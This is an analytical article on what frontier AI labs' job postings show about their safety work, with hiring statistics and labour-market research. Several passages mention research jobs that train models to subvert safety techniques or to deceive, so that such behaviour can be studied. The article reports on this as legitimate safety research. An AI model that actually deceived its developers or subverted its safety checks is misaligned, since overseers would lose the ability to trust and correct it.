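# What job postings reveal about how AI companies define and value safety work

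## Safety jobs at AI companies and why their advertisements are studied

Safety work at AI companies is paid work meant to stop their systems from causing harm. It ranges from testing whether a model will undermine its developers to preparing paperwork for a regulator. Much of the public argument about it concerns the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The labs publish little about how many people do safety work or what it costs them, but they do advertise the jobs. Researchers, journalists and newsletter writers have started to use these advertisements as evidence of which safety tasks the labs will pay for. A posting, meaning one public advertisement for an open role, may lead to no hire, one hire or many.

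### One posting, field by field

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is a fairly typical advertisement for a safety job. The job is in San Francisco, at the company that makes the Claude models. The fields that matter to an outside reader are team, duties, requirements and salary.

The new hire would join the Alignment Science team and often work with three others: Interpretability (which studies what happens inside a model), Fine-Tuning (which adjusts a model after its main training) and the Frontier Red Team (which probes models for dangerous abilities). Anthropic therefore appears to divide its safety research among several specialised groups, though the posting doesn't give their sizes. On the application form, applicants choose the teams that interest them, and Anthropic warns that it will not proceed if none of those teams is hiring. The posting thus recruits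 for several teams at once and can stay online while some of them have no vacancy.

In the duties section of its job posting, Anthropic lists seven research topics and six sample projects. In one project, the hire would train language models to subvert the company's safety techniques, to test how well those techniques hold up. The list shows which problems Anthropic will pay people to work on, and that it wants experiments on working models much more than theory.

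Anthropic wants "significant" experience in software, machine learning or research engineering but only "some familiarity" with technical safety research, which suggests that it expects to hire engineers and teach them the rest. Many suitable applicants could therefore work on making models more capable instead. Anthropic also tells candidates in one passage that they need no formal education credentials, but asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience in the logistics section further down. Most likely, the team wrote the first passage and the second came from a company template, so only the first is much of a guide to what the team wants.

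The last item is the posted pay range, which shows that Anthropic will pay a base salary of $350,000 to $500,000 for the role. The range excludes equity (company shares or rights to them), which Anthropic also grants and which often makes up a large part of a frontier lab employee's income.

Anthropic has used much of this text for some time. An older version, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, lists the same six projects and the same requirements word for word, and a job-board copy dated 30 June 2026 still includes them. Between those versions, the company changed the pay range at least twice and replaced a reading list of papers with the list of topics. The updated parts are better evidence of current plans than the unchanged ones.

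### The kinds of safety work

Safety work contrasts naturally with capabilities work, the research and engineering meant to make models more capable. Five kinds of safety work recur in the labs' postings, and each relates differently to capabilities work.

Alignment research aims to make models pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the models are very capable. One example task in the Anthropic posting is to build "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study how misbehaviour arises. Alignment researchers try to change what a model aims at and capabilities researchers try to change how much it can do, but both run training experiments with much the same tools. Their results overlap too. The role in Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning* involves training models towards honesty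 and good character, and an honest model is also a better product. Another of the Alignment Science team's topics is a system that speeds up alignment research, which could probably speed up other AI research as well.

Evaluations are tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* would design such tests around realistic accounts of how an attacker might proceed. Measuring a model is in principle separate from improving it, but the two can overlap because a good test of a skill can also be used to train that skill. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* (2026) described a team of that name, whose work steered the company's "training, safety, and launch decisions". Another version of the posting places the job in the Agent Post-Training team, "where new model capabilities get made".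 OpenAI still presents the work as progress towards "safe AGI/ASI", meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas. Someone counting safety jobs could defend labelling this one as either safety or capabilities work, but capabilities seems the better fit because the hire would build training environments and help steer OpenAI's largest training runs.

Safeguards work means building and running the filters, monitoring and enforcement that prevent misuse of a released model. One task in Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) is to develop classifiers, which are programs that flag use of the model that looks harmful. Safeguards engineers restrict what people can do with a model but leave its abilities roughly unchanged. They also help ship products, because a lab with dependable filters can release a stronger model sooner.

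Compliance staff show that a company follows laws, standards or its own published policies. Anthropic's *AI Compliance Officer*, a job in Dublin, involves matching internal controls to specific obligations under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and under other countries' rules. The hire for a related Anthropic role would keep a tracker of the company's own commitments under the Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling extreme risks as its models improve. Compliance staff seldom work on models directly, so they are unlikely to be mistaken for capabilities researchers. It is harder to tell whether their work makes anything safer or only documents what other people do.

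Information security protects a lab's systems against theft and tampering. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer*, for example, would design protection for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, which is the reason to count security as safety work. But any large software company would want the same measures, which also protect trade secrets and customer data. Analysts differ on whether to include security staff in a count of safety jobs, and the choice can change the total a good deal.

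Outside the frontier labs the usual corporate label is responsible AI, which covers fairness, transparency, governance and ethics.

These kinds overlap inside single teams. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* describes a Preparedness team that measures dangerous capabilities, keeps safeguards and security on track, and maintains the company's own policy on severe risks, so one group handles evaluations, safeguards and something close to compliance. Department labels are an unreliable guide to safety work. OpenAI's careers page, in a version with 817 openings, lists each job's title, team and location, and the company files *Data Scientist, Preparedness* under Data Science and an analytics engineer for Safety Systems under Applied AI Engineering. Anthropic put *Machine Learning Engineer, Safeguards* under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)" and now puts the similar role above under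 "AI Research & Engineering". A count by department would show a fall in safety hiring at Anthropic, with little or no change in the work.

### Why outsiders turn to careers pages

The direct evidence would be a lab's budget, its headcount by function, and its internal ranking of projects, but outsiders mostly lack these. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, argued that the labs' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, but had to rely on "a rough estimate". At the news site The Information, Palazzolo maintains an organisation chart of Anthropic, last updated in May 2026, which puts the company at around 3,000 employees, compared with roughly 300 in December 2023, but that total doesn't show how many of them do safety work.

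AI companies have generally been disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much AI developers reveal about their models, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index mainly covers matters such as training data, computing power and the effects of released models, so it bears on staffing only indirectly. Some financial information has become public, however. Anthropic filed a public prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in October 2026 ahead of a sale of shares, which allowed the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) to report in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. These figures don't show whom the company plans to hire, and job advertisements are still the best source for an outsider who wants to know what sort of safety researcher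 a lab is looking for.

Public promises have also become weaker evidence of what AI companies intend. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). If a company can withdraw a pledge with few consequences, observers will look for signs of intent that cost money, such as salaries.

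Companies have to advertise jobs publicly if they want strangers to apply. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) used these advertisements to study the labs' strategies. For example, they used an OpenAI advertisement for a camera software engineer, along with related postings, to infer that the company was working on a portable device with a camera. They also noted limits to the method, since a team with 20 open roles might be large and growing or might not exist yet, and a single listing could produce ten hires or none.

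Inferences from a lack of postings are even less reliable. The newsletter article *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* found the most safety openings at Anthropic and observed that OpenAI's Alignment team "isn't publicly hiring". It took this as adding to other signs that safety is a low priority at OpenAI, such as the closure of two safety teams in 2024. That may be right, but a team may also have no postings because it is full or recruits through personal contacts.

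### Three readings of the same advertisements

Suppose a lab posts twenty safety jobs. There are three main accounts of why, and each has a serious case behind it.

On the first account, postings reveal real priorities because hiring costs money. Besides salaries, alignment researchers need computing power and managers' time, and a lab that hires a strong machine learning engineer for alignment gives up what that engineer could have done for its next model. Specialists also read postings closely, and a recruit who was promised safety research and given product work will notice within weeks and tell friends in a small field. Recruiters have to be specific to attract the right people, so they let slip things a press office would hold back, as with OpenAI's camera. However, nearly all of the cost comes from employing someone, and very little from advertising the job. A posting that stays up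 unfilled for a year costs the company almost nothing. The argument therefore works for postings that lead to jobs, and outsiders usually cannot tell which ones do.

The second account treats postings as partly recruitment and reputation. An advertisement exists to persuade, and many people who could work at any lab would like to think that their employer is the careful one. Anthropic opens its postings for alignment researchers, security engineers and compliance officers with the same paragraph about safe and beneficial AI, and it asks applicants for the security job to have a "passion for AI safety". Journalists, regulators and existing staff can read these postings too. A company can sincerely believe in its mission and also find it useful for hiring. Safety language that goes beyond a job's safety duties would support this account, and OpenAI's evaluations job inside a capabilities team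 looks like an example. So would language that changes with the audience. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wants to sound normal to investors. That is one commentator's view of a document with its own legal conventions, but the contrast with the job advertisements is clear.

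According to the third account, labs hire safety staff because laws and customers require it, and would do so whatever their leaders believed. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes the law's safety and transparency requirements for catastrophic risks as the first in the United States. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said developers would have to publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a powerful new model, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, and would face fines for breaking the commitments in their own frameworks. Labs need staff to run these assessments and write these reports. Business customers also put pressure on labs. For the compliance job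 in Dublin, Anthropic prefers candidates who know ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that companies can use to reassure buyers.

The timing complicates this account, because Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, before SB 53 became law. Anthropic maintains that much of its SB 53 framework grew out of practices it had followed for years, though it has an interest in saying so. Some safety jobs may well have begun as a choice and become an obligation later. The law would then explain why a lab cannot easily cut those jobs, but not why it created them. The wording of a posting will rarely show whether a job is still voluntary or has become an obligation.

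All three accounts can be true of one company, in different proportions for different jobs. An advertisement for an EU AI Act compliance officer is weak evidence of a company's priorities, since any company subject to the Act needs somebody to do that work. Advertisements for alignment researchers are more informative. None of the SB 53 duties above requires a lab to train models to subvert its own safety techniques, so legal pressure is unlikely to explain why a lab keeps hiring people to do so. Reputation could still explain the advertisements, but less convincingly if the lab fills the jobs, pays them like capabilities jobs and keeps the teams together for years.

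## What labour-market research says about reading job advertisements

An advertisement for a safety job is better evidence if the lab then fills the job. Studies by labour economists suggest that advertising tracks hiring fairly well across large groups of ordinary employers, but they give much less support to conclusions drawn from one company's careers page.

### How economists turn postings into data

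Two of the main studies use data from Burning Glass Technologies, a firm that gathered postings from about 40,000 job boards and company websites. It removed duplicates and coded each posting into around 70 standard fields, such as occupation, location and required education, along with thousands of specific skills.

Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, used 87 million of these US postings, from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015. To find out whether the 2007–09 recession had changed the kind of worker employers wanted, they compared cities where employment fell a lot with cities where it fell less. In the hard-hit cities, postings became about 5 percentage points more likely to include requirements for education and experience, and about 3 points more likely to include requirements for cognitive and computer skills. The same firms kept these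 higher requirements until at least 2015, when most local labour markets had recovered. Hershbein and Kahn concluded that these firms had reorganised around machines and more skilled staff.

Hershbein and Kahn also used a large government household survey to check whether the workforce had changed along with the advertisements, since online advertising is cheap and a firm might ask for a lot just to see who is available. Relative to other states, employment in the harder-hit states had shifted from high-school dropouts towards people with more education, and the average worker had about a fifth of a year more experience. The workforce had therefore moved in the same direction as the advertisements, which is good evidence that stated requirements have some connection, on average, to who gets the jobs. However, a comparison of whole states can't show that any particular firm hired the people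 it advertised for.

Deming and Kahn (2017), in *Skill Requirements across Firms and Labor Markets*, studied differences between employers by sorting the keywords in nearly 45 million advertisements for professional jobs into ten general skills. An advertisement counted as asking for cognitive skills if it included at least one term such as "problem solving" or "research". Only 13% of the advertisements stated a wage, so Deming and Kahn matched the advertisements to official wage data for each occupation in each city. Wages were 1.1% higher where the share of advertisements asking for cognitive skills was 10 percentage points higher. For social skills, the figure was 4.3%. With stricter controls for city, industry and detailed occupation, the figures fell to 0.8% and 0.5%. The wording of advertisements is therefore related to pay, but simple comparisons can greatly exaggerate the relationship.

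Deming and Kahn also found that, for most skills, the employer accounted for nearly 30% of the variation in whether an advertisement asked for the skill, while the occupation accounted for only 2% to 8%. They couldn't tell how much of this reflected real differences in the work and how much reflected different recruiting strategies. So if Anthropic mentions safety more often than OpenAI in postings for similar jobs, part of the gap may come from how each company writes its advertisements. It is safer to compare one lab's postings with each other, across roles or over time.

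Omissions from job advertisements are hard to interpret too. Deming and Kahn point out that an employer may leave social skills out of a sales advertisement because everyone assumes the job requires them. A lab could likewise leave safety out of a research posting because it expects all its researchers to think about safety, or because none of them do.

Online postings also don't represent all jobs equally. Fabo and Mýtna Kureková (2022) discuss this weakness in *Methodological issues related to the use of online labour market data*, a review for the International Labour Organization. Computing and mathematical jobs' share of the Burning Glass data was more than four times their share of US employment. This is mostly good news for studying AI labs, since they hire heavily in occupations that employers advertise online.

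### How often an opening becomes a hire

The best figures on openings and hires come from a monthly US government survey of about 16,000 workplaces. Employers report a vacancy if a specific position exists, work could start within 30 days and they are actively looking for someone from outside. *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* (Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger, 2013) analysed the responses for 2001 to 2006. On average, employers made 1.3 hires in a month for each vacancy open at the end of the previous month. The ratio was 3.1 in construction, 0.8 in the information sector and 0.7 at workplaces with more than 1,000 employees. Openings and hires are related, but the same number of openings can mean very different amounts of hiring.

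In the same data, workplaces that had reported no vacancy at the end of one month made 42% of all hires in the next. Davis and colleagues attribute at least part of this to jobs that employers opened and filled between two monthly reports. Workshift's *Job Postings Aren't Jobs*, a commentary by labour-market researchers, therefore probably reads too much into the number when it treats it as a sign that hiring depends heavily on channels other than postings. *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* (2009), an earlier version of the study by Davis and colleagues, is a better guide to hidden hiring. It estimates that more than one in six hires happen without any vacancy as the survey defines it. Since the survey counts word-of-mouth recruitment as a vacancy, the share of hires without a public advertisement could be higher still.

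Davis and colleagues estimated that US workplaces with stable employment filled 1% to 2% of their vacancies per day, while those growing by 7% or more in a month filled over 10%. Anthropic grew roughly tenfold between December 2023 and May 2026, or about 8% a month. If it followed the US pattern, its typical vacancy would last less than ten days. But it may well not follow that pattern, because it recruits scarce specialists and some of its postings cover several positions.

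Still, differences in how quickly jobs are filled can badly distort a count of openings. The number of openings visible on a given day is roughly the rate of hiring multiplied by the time each job stays open. Suppose a lab hires ten salespeople and ten alignment researchers every month, and takes 9 days to fill a sales job but 90 days to fill an alignment job. On a typical day, its careers page will list 3 sales jobs and 30 alignment jobs. An outsider might conclude that the lab is hiring ten times as many alignment researchers as salespeople, when it is hiring equal numbers. A long list of safety openings may therefore mean that a lab is having trouble filling them. Saving the careers page every week would show how long each posting stays up, but not whether it disappeared because the lab hired someone or because it dropped the role.

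### Known sources of error

Some employers advertise jobs that they have no immediate plan to fill. *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (2024) searches for these "ghost jobs" in the interview reviews that applicants leave on Glassdoor, a site where workers rate employers. In one review, an applicant for a product design job at the company 2U described spending almost a whole day in interviews. 2U was suspected of collecting candidates in case its current staff quit. But applicants seldom know why a company didn't hire them, and an employer that can't decide can look much like one that never meant to hire. Workshift's contributors call the same practice "résumé harvesting", and add that some employers advertise jobs for which they have already chosen someone. They know of no analysis of how often advertisements lead to successful hires, so there is no good base rate to apply to a lab's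 safety postings.

Permanently open postings are a milder problem, because the employer may still hire from them. For example, Anthropic labels its alignment finetuning advertisement an "expression of interest". Counting it as a current vacancy would overstate demand, but it suggests that Anthropic wants to hear from alignment finetuning candidates over a long period.

A single posting can also lead to many hires. The government survey avoids this problem by asking employers about positions, but a careers page normally doesn't say how many positions each advertisement covers. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one listing might yield ten hires or none. This probably applies most to broad roles such as "research engineer", while an advertisement for a compliance officer in Dublin more likely stands for one job. A count of postings could therefore understate research hiring relative to compliance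 hiring.

Senior jobs are often not advertised. Workshift's contributors note that some firms hire without posting the job. A lab looking for a head of safety would probably approach a few known people privately, although none of these studies gives a figure for how many senior roles are filled this way. If this guess is right, outsiders will learn least from careers pages about the people with the most power over safety decisions.

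Much of the text in a posting has little to do with the job. Workshift cites an analysis in which a typical advertisement of roughly 1,000 words had fewer than 200 on skills. Human resources departments add material to satisfy company rules and state laws. When a lab has many postings, a reader can simply delete the text they share and read the rest.

Classifying jobs by title also introduces errors. Researchers tested four programs that assign job titles to official US occupations, using 65,645 pairs of titles and codes. At the most detailed level, the programs were right 30% to 49% of the time. Counting safety jobs by title is harder still, because safety work isn't an official occupation and there are no official codes to check the count against. But the labs list only hundreds of jobs, so one person can read the duties in full.

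Large samples reduce some of these errors but not others. Hershbein and Kahn's sample covered more than 157,000 employers, so one firm's ghost jobs hardly affected the results. In a study of three or four labs, one company's habits can determine the result. Adding more postings from the same lab won't help if they all share a template.

### What mission language does to applicants

Researchers have tested how job seekers respond when told that an employer does good. In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a firm and recruited real workers from more than 1,100 job seekers. They varied the wage and whether they presented the work as socially oriented. The social message raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% wage increase would have. The people it attracted were also more productive and did better work.

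In one experiment in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) posed as a fictitious company and recruited 500 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do tiny tasks for small payments. She told a randomly chosen majority about the company's charitable giving. Each worker then stated the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute task. Burbano drew the actual payment at random and gave the task only to workers who had said they would accept that amount, so nobody could gain by overstating their price. After she dropped repeat entries and careless or irrational answers, 434 workers remained. Those who saw a charity message asked for 14.0 cents on average, against 15.8 cents for the rest, an 11% difference that was only marginally significant. The effect was much larger among workers with perfect approval ratings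 from past employers. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message removed about 6 cents of that premium.

In Burbano's other experiment, a real start-up advertised two data-entry jobs on Elance, a marketplace for freelancers. Some applicants read that the company aimed to have a positive impact on the community and the environment, and the others did not. Of the 79 people who went on to bid, those who had read the message bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average for the rest. But the gap shrank to $49 with controls for applicants' characteristics, and to $28 when she also dropped bids more than three standard deviations from the mean. By chance, 46% of the control group lived in the United States, compared with only 26% of the others, although controlling for location did not remove the effect. The message also promised excellent service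 to customers, which might have influenced bids by itself.

Together, these experiments make it likely that mission language brings in more applicants and lowers the pay some of them demand. The size of the effect at a frontier lab is unknown, because people choosing a career at $350,000 a year or more have better information and more at stake than someone bidding for a week of data entry. Some scientists also accept lower pay for the freedom to publish, so the basic trade-off isn't confined to small online jobs.

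The start-up on Elance stated its good intentions in a few lines, without proof, and applicants asked for less pay. A lab therefore has a commercial reason to put a safety mission in its job advertisements, whether or not its leaders mean it.

The same reasoning extends to jobs with no safety duties. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, workers who took the charity programme as a sign that the employer would treat them well asked for about 4 cents less than those who did not. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that workers can respond to a cause without caring about it. A salesperson with no interest in AI risk might still prefer a company that sounds conscientious. So an employer that mentions its safety mission in every advertisement, including those for sales roles, may be doing so for sensible recruiting reasons and does not necessarily regard sales as safety work.

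If a lab uses the same mission paragraph in postings for alignment researchers and account managers, that paragraph doesn't help an outsider tell the roles apart. The specific duties are more useful, because a lab has little reason to include a task like training deceptive models in a sales advertisement.

### Corporate claims and hiring in another field

In *Diversity Washing*, Baker, Larcker, McClure and colleagues (2024) studied publicly traded US companies and found large discrepancies between their public commitments to diversity and their hiring. Some companies discussed diversity far more than the gender and racial mix of their staff justified. These companies got better scores from organisations that rate firms on social and environmental conduct, and attracted more money from investors who care about such scores. They were also more likely to commit discrimination violations.

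The incentives at AI labs are similar in some ways. Talking about safety takes little effort, and the people who reward it, such as customers and outside raters, usually can't see how many staff work on it. At least one lab has probably exaggerated. But the diversity findings don't show how much the labs exaggerate, and the comparison is weak in several ways.

A company can't easily redefine the gender or race of its employees, but a lab decides for itself which jobs to call safety jobs, so it could increase its apparent safety staff by renaming a team. That makes "safety washing" easier to do and harder to detect. A study of frontier labs would also have only a handful of companies to examine and would have to rely on close reading of each, whereas Baker and colleagues could look for patterns across a large sample of firms.

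Job advertisements also have a different audience from diversity reports, which may give labs more reason to be honest. Investors who read a diversity report may never meet the workforce, whereas safety researchers soon notice if a lab has misdescribed their job. This incentive should be strongest for specialised research jobs and is probably much weaker for general mission statements, which are too vague for a new employee to check against the job.

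### What a posting supports

An outsider with a single posting from a lab can reasonably infer that:

- the company was considering paying someone for the specific duties listed, at least when it wrote them;
- it wanted roughly the background described, with more weight on requirements unique to that posting than on those in the company template;
- its plans have probably changed, if an older version of the same posting lists different duties.

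Without other evidence, the outsider can't infer:

- how many people the company hired, or whether it hired anyone;
- the size of the team, or safety's share of staff or budget;
- that a job matters more to the company because its advertisement mentions the safety mission;
- that a team with no openings is small, shrinking or out of favour.

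## How many of the frontier labs' openings are for safety

The share of a lab's advertised jobs that are for safety depends on which jobs count as safety jobs. For Anthropic in May 2026, the same data give a share of 4%, 15% or 21% under different definitions. A careers page also can't show how many safety staff a lab employs.

### Sales openings outnumber research openings

Denain and Hutcheson made the best count by type of job for Epoch AI in early March 2026. They sorted the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), and compared Anthropic and OpenAI with a year earlier. Go-to-market roles, meaning sales and the jobs that support it, were the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Their share of openings had grown from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Much of that growth came from roles for technical staff who help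 customers adopt AI, which rose from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

Denain and Hutcheson don't report a separate share for safety, so we can only make a loose guess from the research figures. If all alignment research is counted as research, it made up at most 12% of Anthropic's openings and 7% of OpenAI's, and probably much less, since both companies also recruit researchers for capabilities work. Safety's total share could be above or below these figures, because safeguards engineers, compliance officers and security staff would mostly be counted outside research.

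The share of a lab's openings that are for safety can shrink while the number of safety openings grows. Suppose a lab has 200 openings, 20 of them for safety, and a year later has 600, 42 of them for safety. The safety share has dropped from 10% to 7%, but the lab is advertising more than twice as many safety jobs. Something like this could easily have happened at companies growing as fast as Anthropic and OpenAI.

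It is also unclear how fast safety hiring should grow when sales hiring grows quickly. More customers mean more misuse to catch, so a safeguards team probably needs to grow with the business. But a team that studies whether models deceive their developers has about the same amount of work however many people use the model. A falling share of openings would therefore be more worrying for safeguards work than for alignment research, where the number of jobs matters more than the share.

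### Eighteen safety jobs or ninety-one

An anonymous website, *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, does count safety openings separately. It collected 3,156 openings at 25 AI companies in May 2026 and sorted them into 14 categories. Anonymous data deserve some suspicion, but the site's figures for go-to-market roles, about 30% of openings at Anthropic and 29% at OpenAI, are very close to what Denain and Hutcheson had found two months earlier. So the sorting seems reasonable, at least for a category that is easy to recognise.

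At Anthropic, the site found 18 openings in safety and alignment, 48 in trust and safety (teams that stop people from abusing a product) and 25 in legal and compliance. It counted all 91 as safety jobs, or 21% of Anthropic's openings, which implies a total of about 430. The count falls to 66, or 15%, without the legal and compliance jobs, and to 18, or 4%, with safety and alignment alone.

The middle figure, 15%, is the most defensible of the three. Trust and safety staff at Anthropic do safeguards work, so they belong in a count of people paid to prevent harm. Many lawyers do not. In March, Denain and Hutcheson found three legal openings at Anthropic for negotiating data-centre contracts, which is not safety work. But 15% may be a little low, because the legal group probably also includes some safety jobs, such as the EU AI Act compliance officer in Dublin. The site's profile of Anthropic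 also has no category for information security, so those jobs could be counted under any of the others.

The choice of definition also affects which lab looks most committed to safety. The site found six safety and alignment openings at Google DeepMind, or about 9% of the lab's 67 or so openings. On this narrow definition, DeepMind had twice Anthropic's share with a third as many safety openings. The main reason is that DeepMind had only one go-to-market opening, since Google's own sales organisation sells its models. If a parent company did the hiring for Anthropic's 130 go-to-market openings, Anthropic's narrow share would rise from 4% to 6% with the same safety hiring. DeepMind also had so few openings that two more or two fewer in safety would move its share by 3 percentage points.

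OpenAI had 58 trust and safety openings, around 9% of its total, compared with 91, or 11%, at Anthropic. The gap is smaller than the two companies' reputations would suggest. The website attributes OpenAI's openings to the demands of government contracts and Anthropic's to the requirements of selling to large companies and governments. This may be partly true, but a count of openings can't establish why a company created them.

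Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar jobs, taking them as a sign that Anthropic was "putting money behind its belief" in the dangers of AI. In July 2026 it counted 32 Anthropic openings for people who would stop the company's models from helping with explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams, cybercrime and other harms. An Anthropic spokesperson said the alarming job titles name the exact harm because that helps attract the right specialists.

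*AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic had almost as many safety openings if trust and safety roles count, and about a quarter as many if they don't. The comparison favours the specialist organisations because it includes all their vacancies, even those for a chief of staff, whereas none of the safety totals above would include a job recruiting alignment researchers for Anthropic.

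### How much one snapshot can mislead

The newsletter article *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to sort every opening at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind into eight functions. The article is undated, but it describes a project done "over the holiday" and looks back on work from 2025, so the count probably dates from around the end of that year.

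One of these functions is "Safety/Security", which combines AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineering. Alignment and interpretability come under "Research". An engineer who protects the company's internal network would therefore count towards safety, while a researcher who trains models to deceive in order to study deception would not. A lab could rank first in this category by hiring only security engineers. However, the newsletter also noted that Anthropic was recruiting machine learning engineers for its Safeguards team, while OpenAI's openings were for traditional security. So although the category is a poor one, the newsletter's conclusion that Anthropic had the most safety openings is probably right.

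Its claim that OpenAI's Alignment team wasn't publicly hiring is much weaker. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page built from an archive of the company's public job board, listed 749 open roles on 21 August 2026. One of them, *Researcher, Alignment*, had opened 2.0 years earlier, and *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training* had opened 3.2 years earlier. If those dates are right, both roles opened well before the newsletter's count. OpenAI may have hidden the alignment posting and later restored it with its original date, or Claude Code may have missed it or put it in another category. Whatever the explanation, the posting's absence from the count was poor evidence that OpenAI had lost interest in safety.

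Two of the ten oldest OpenAI openings on FirstIn's list, one for an alignment researcher and one for a plain *Data Engineer*, look more like permanently open postings than jobs that OpenAI can't fill. The alignment job has been open for two years and the data engineer job for 2.9, and OpenAI has surely hired a data engineer in that time. FirstIn suggests instead that a job stays open for months because standards are high, the pay is wrong or nobody accepts.

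The counts of research jobs differ even more. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* found only seven research openings at OpenAI, which had ten named research teams. It said the teams might be full or recruiting privately, but argued that OpenAI had more likely moved on from research to shipping products, because the company also had 31 openings for product engineers. Only a couple of months later, Denain and Hutcheson put research at 7% of OpenAI's openings. They also found 21 openings for chip development, 3% of the company's list, which implies about 700 openings in total and around 50 in research.

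OpenAI might have opened dozens of research jobs in the new year, or the two counts might have defined research differently, or the first count might have been incomplete. The sales figures give some reason to suspect the counting methods. The newsletter put go-to-market roles at about 40% of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI, while Denain and Hutcheson found 31% and 28% in March, even though they reported that the share had been rising over the year. Someone who took the newsletter as a baseline and the March figures as an update would report, perhaps wrongly, that OpenAI had increased its research openings sevenfold and made sales a much lower priority.

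Researchers can track the share of openings that are for safety by applying one method to the same source repeatedly. Epoch AI's industry data page, *Leading AI companies*, includes *Frontier Lab Hiring*, a daily archive of postings at Anthropic and OpenAI that Epoch AI updated on 25 November 2026. A researcher can choose a definition of safety work, apply it to every day in the archive and see whether the share rises or falls, then check whether the trend still holds under a second definition. The trend is more informative than a single percentage because a definition that is slightly too broad will usually be too broad in every month, which distorts the level more than the trend. However, a relabelled team can still look like a change in hiring, and the archive doesn't cover Google DeepMind.

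### What a curated job board adds

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that helps people find careers tackling what it considers the world's most pressing problems, runs a job board that covers many employers over a longer period. Between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, the board listed 3,654 postings in AI safety and security. The organisation tags each posting with the skills that matter most for the job. A posting can have more than one tag, so the percentages for a group of employers can add up to more than 100%.

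AI labs account for 645 of these postings, if the group consists of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anthropic posted 253 of them. The table compares the labs with three other kinds of employer, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

| Employer | Postings | Most common skill tags |
|---|---|---|
| AI labs | 645 | Information security 48.7%, software engineering 39.2%, research 37.1% |
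| Non-profits | 440 | Research 46.6%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 85.6%, policy 22.3%, information security 19.7% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | Research 54.4%, policy 39.1%, software engineering 33% |

The labs posted fewer than a fifth of all the jobs in the data but nearly half of those tagged as information security. This makes sense, because frontier labs, unlike most non-profits, have model weights worth stealing. Most of the labs' postings on this board were not for research, which was less common among them than in any of the other three groups.

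The count therefore depends heavily on whether it includes security jobs. Of the 645 lab postings, 314 carry the security tag, and leaving them out reduces the count to 331. But this excludes some safety work, because the tag describes a skill rather than the purpose of a job. For example, testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks requires security skills and is safety work by almost any definition. Of the 314 security postings, 52 also carry the research tag. Keeping those 52 and dropping the other 262 gives a count of 383.

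A stricter analyst might count only the 239 lab postings tagged as research, or 187 after excluding the 52 that also involve security. Depending on the definition, the total from the same 645 postings can be 187, 239, 331, 383 or 645, and the largest is more than three times the smallest. All five totals are arithmetically correct and none requires a dishonest choice, but an analyst who wants to show that labs care about safety will be tempted to use 645, while a critic will be tempted to use 187.

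These choices directly affect any estimate of the share of a lab's openings that are for safety. Suppose a lab has 500 openings, 60 of which appear on the board, and security jobs make up the usual 48.7% of those 60. The lab's safety share is 12% with security jobs included and about 6% without them. Comparisons between labs can also mislead if one lab is expanding its security team that year.

The board can't show what share of the labs' openings were for safety, because it lists only some of the jobs they were advertising and doesn't record how many others there were. 80,000 Hours picks publicly advertised jobs that it thinks will either help to solve an important problem or give people the skills and connections to do so later. It tries to exclude jobs that are about safety in name only. The 645 postings therefore reflect one organisation's judgement of which jobs are useful. They also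 include Google jobs outside Google DeepMind, such as a policy specialist for AI transparency.

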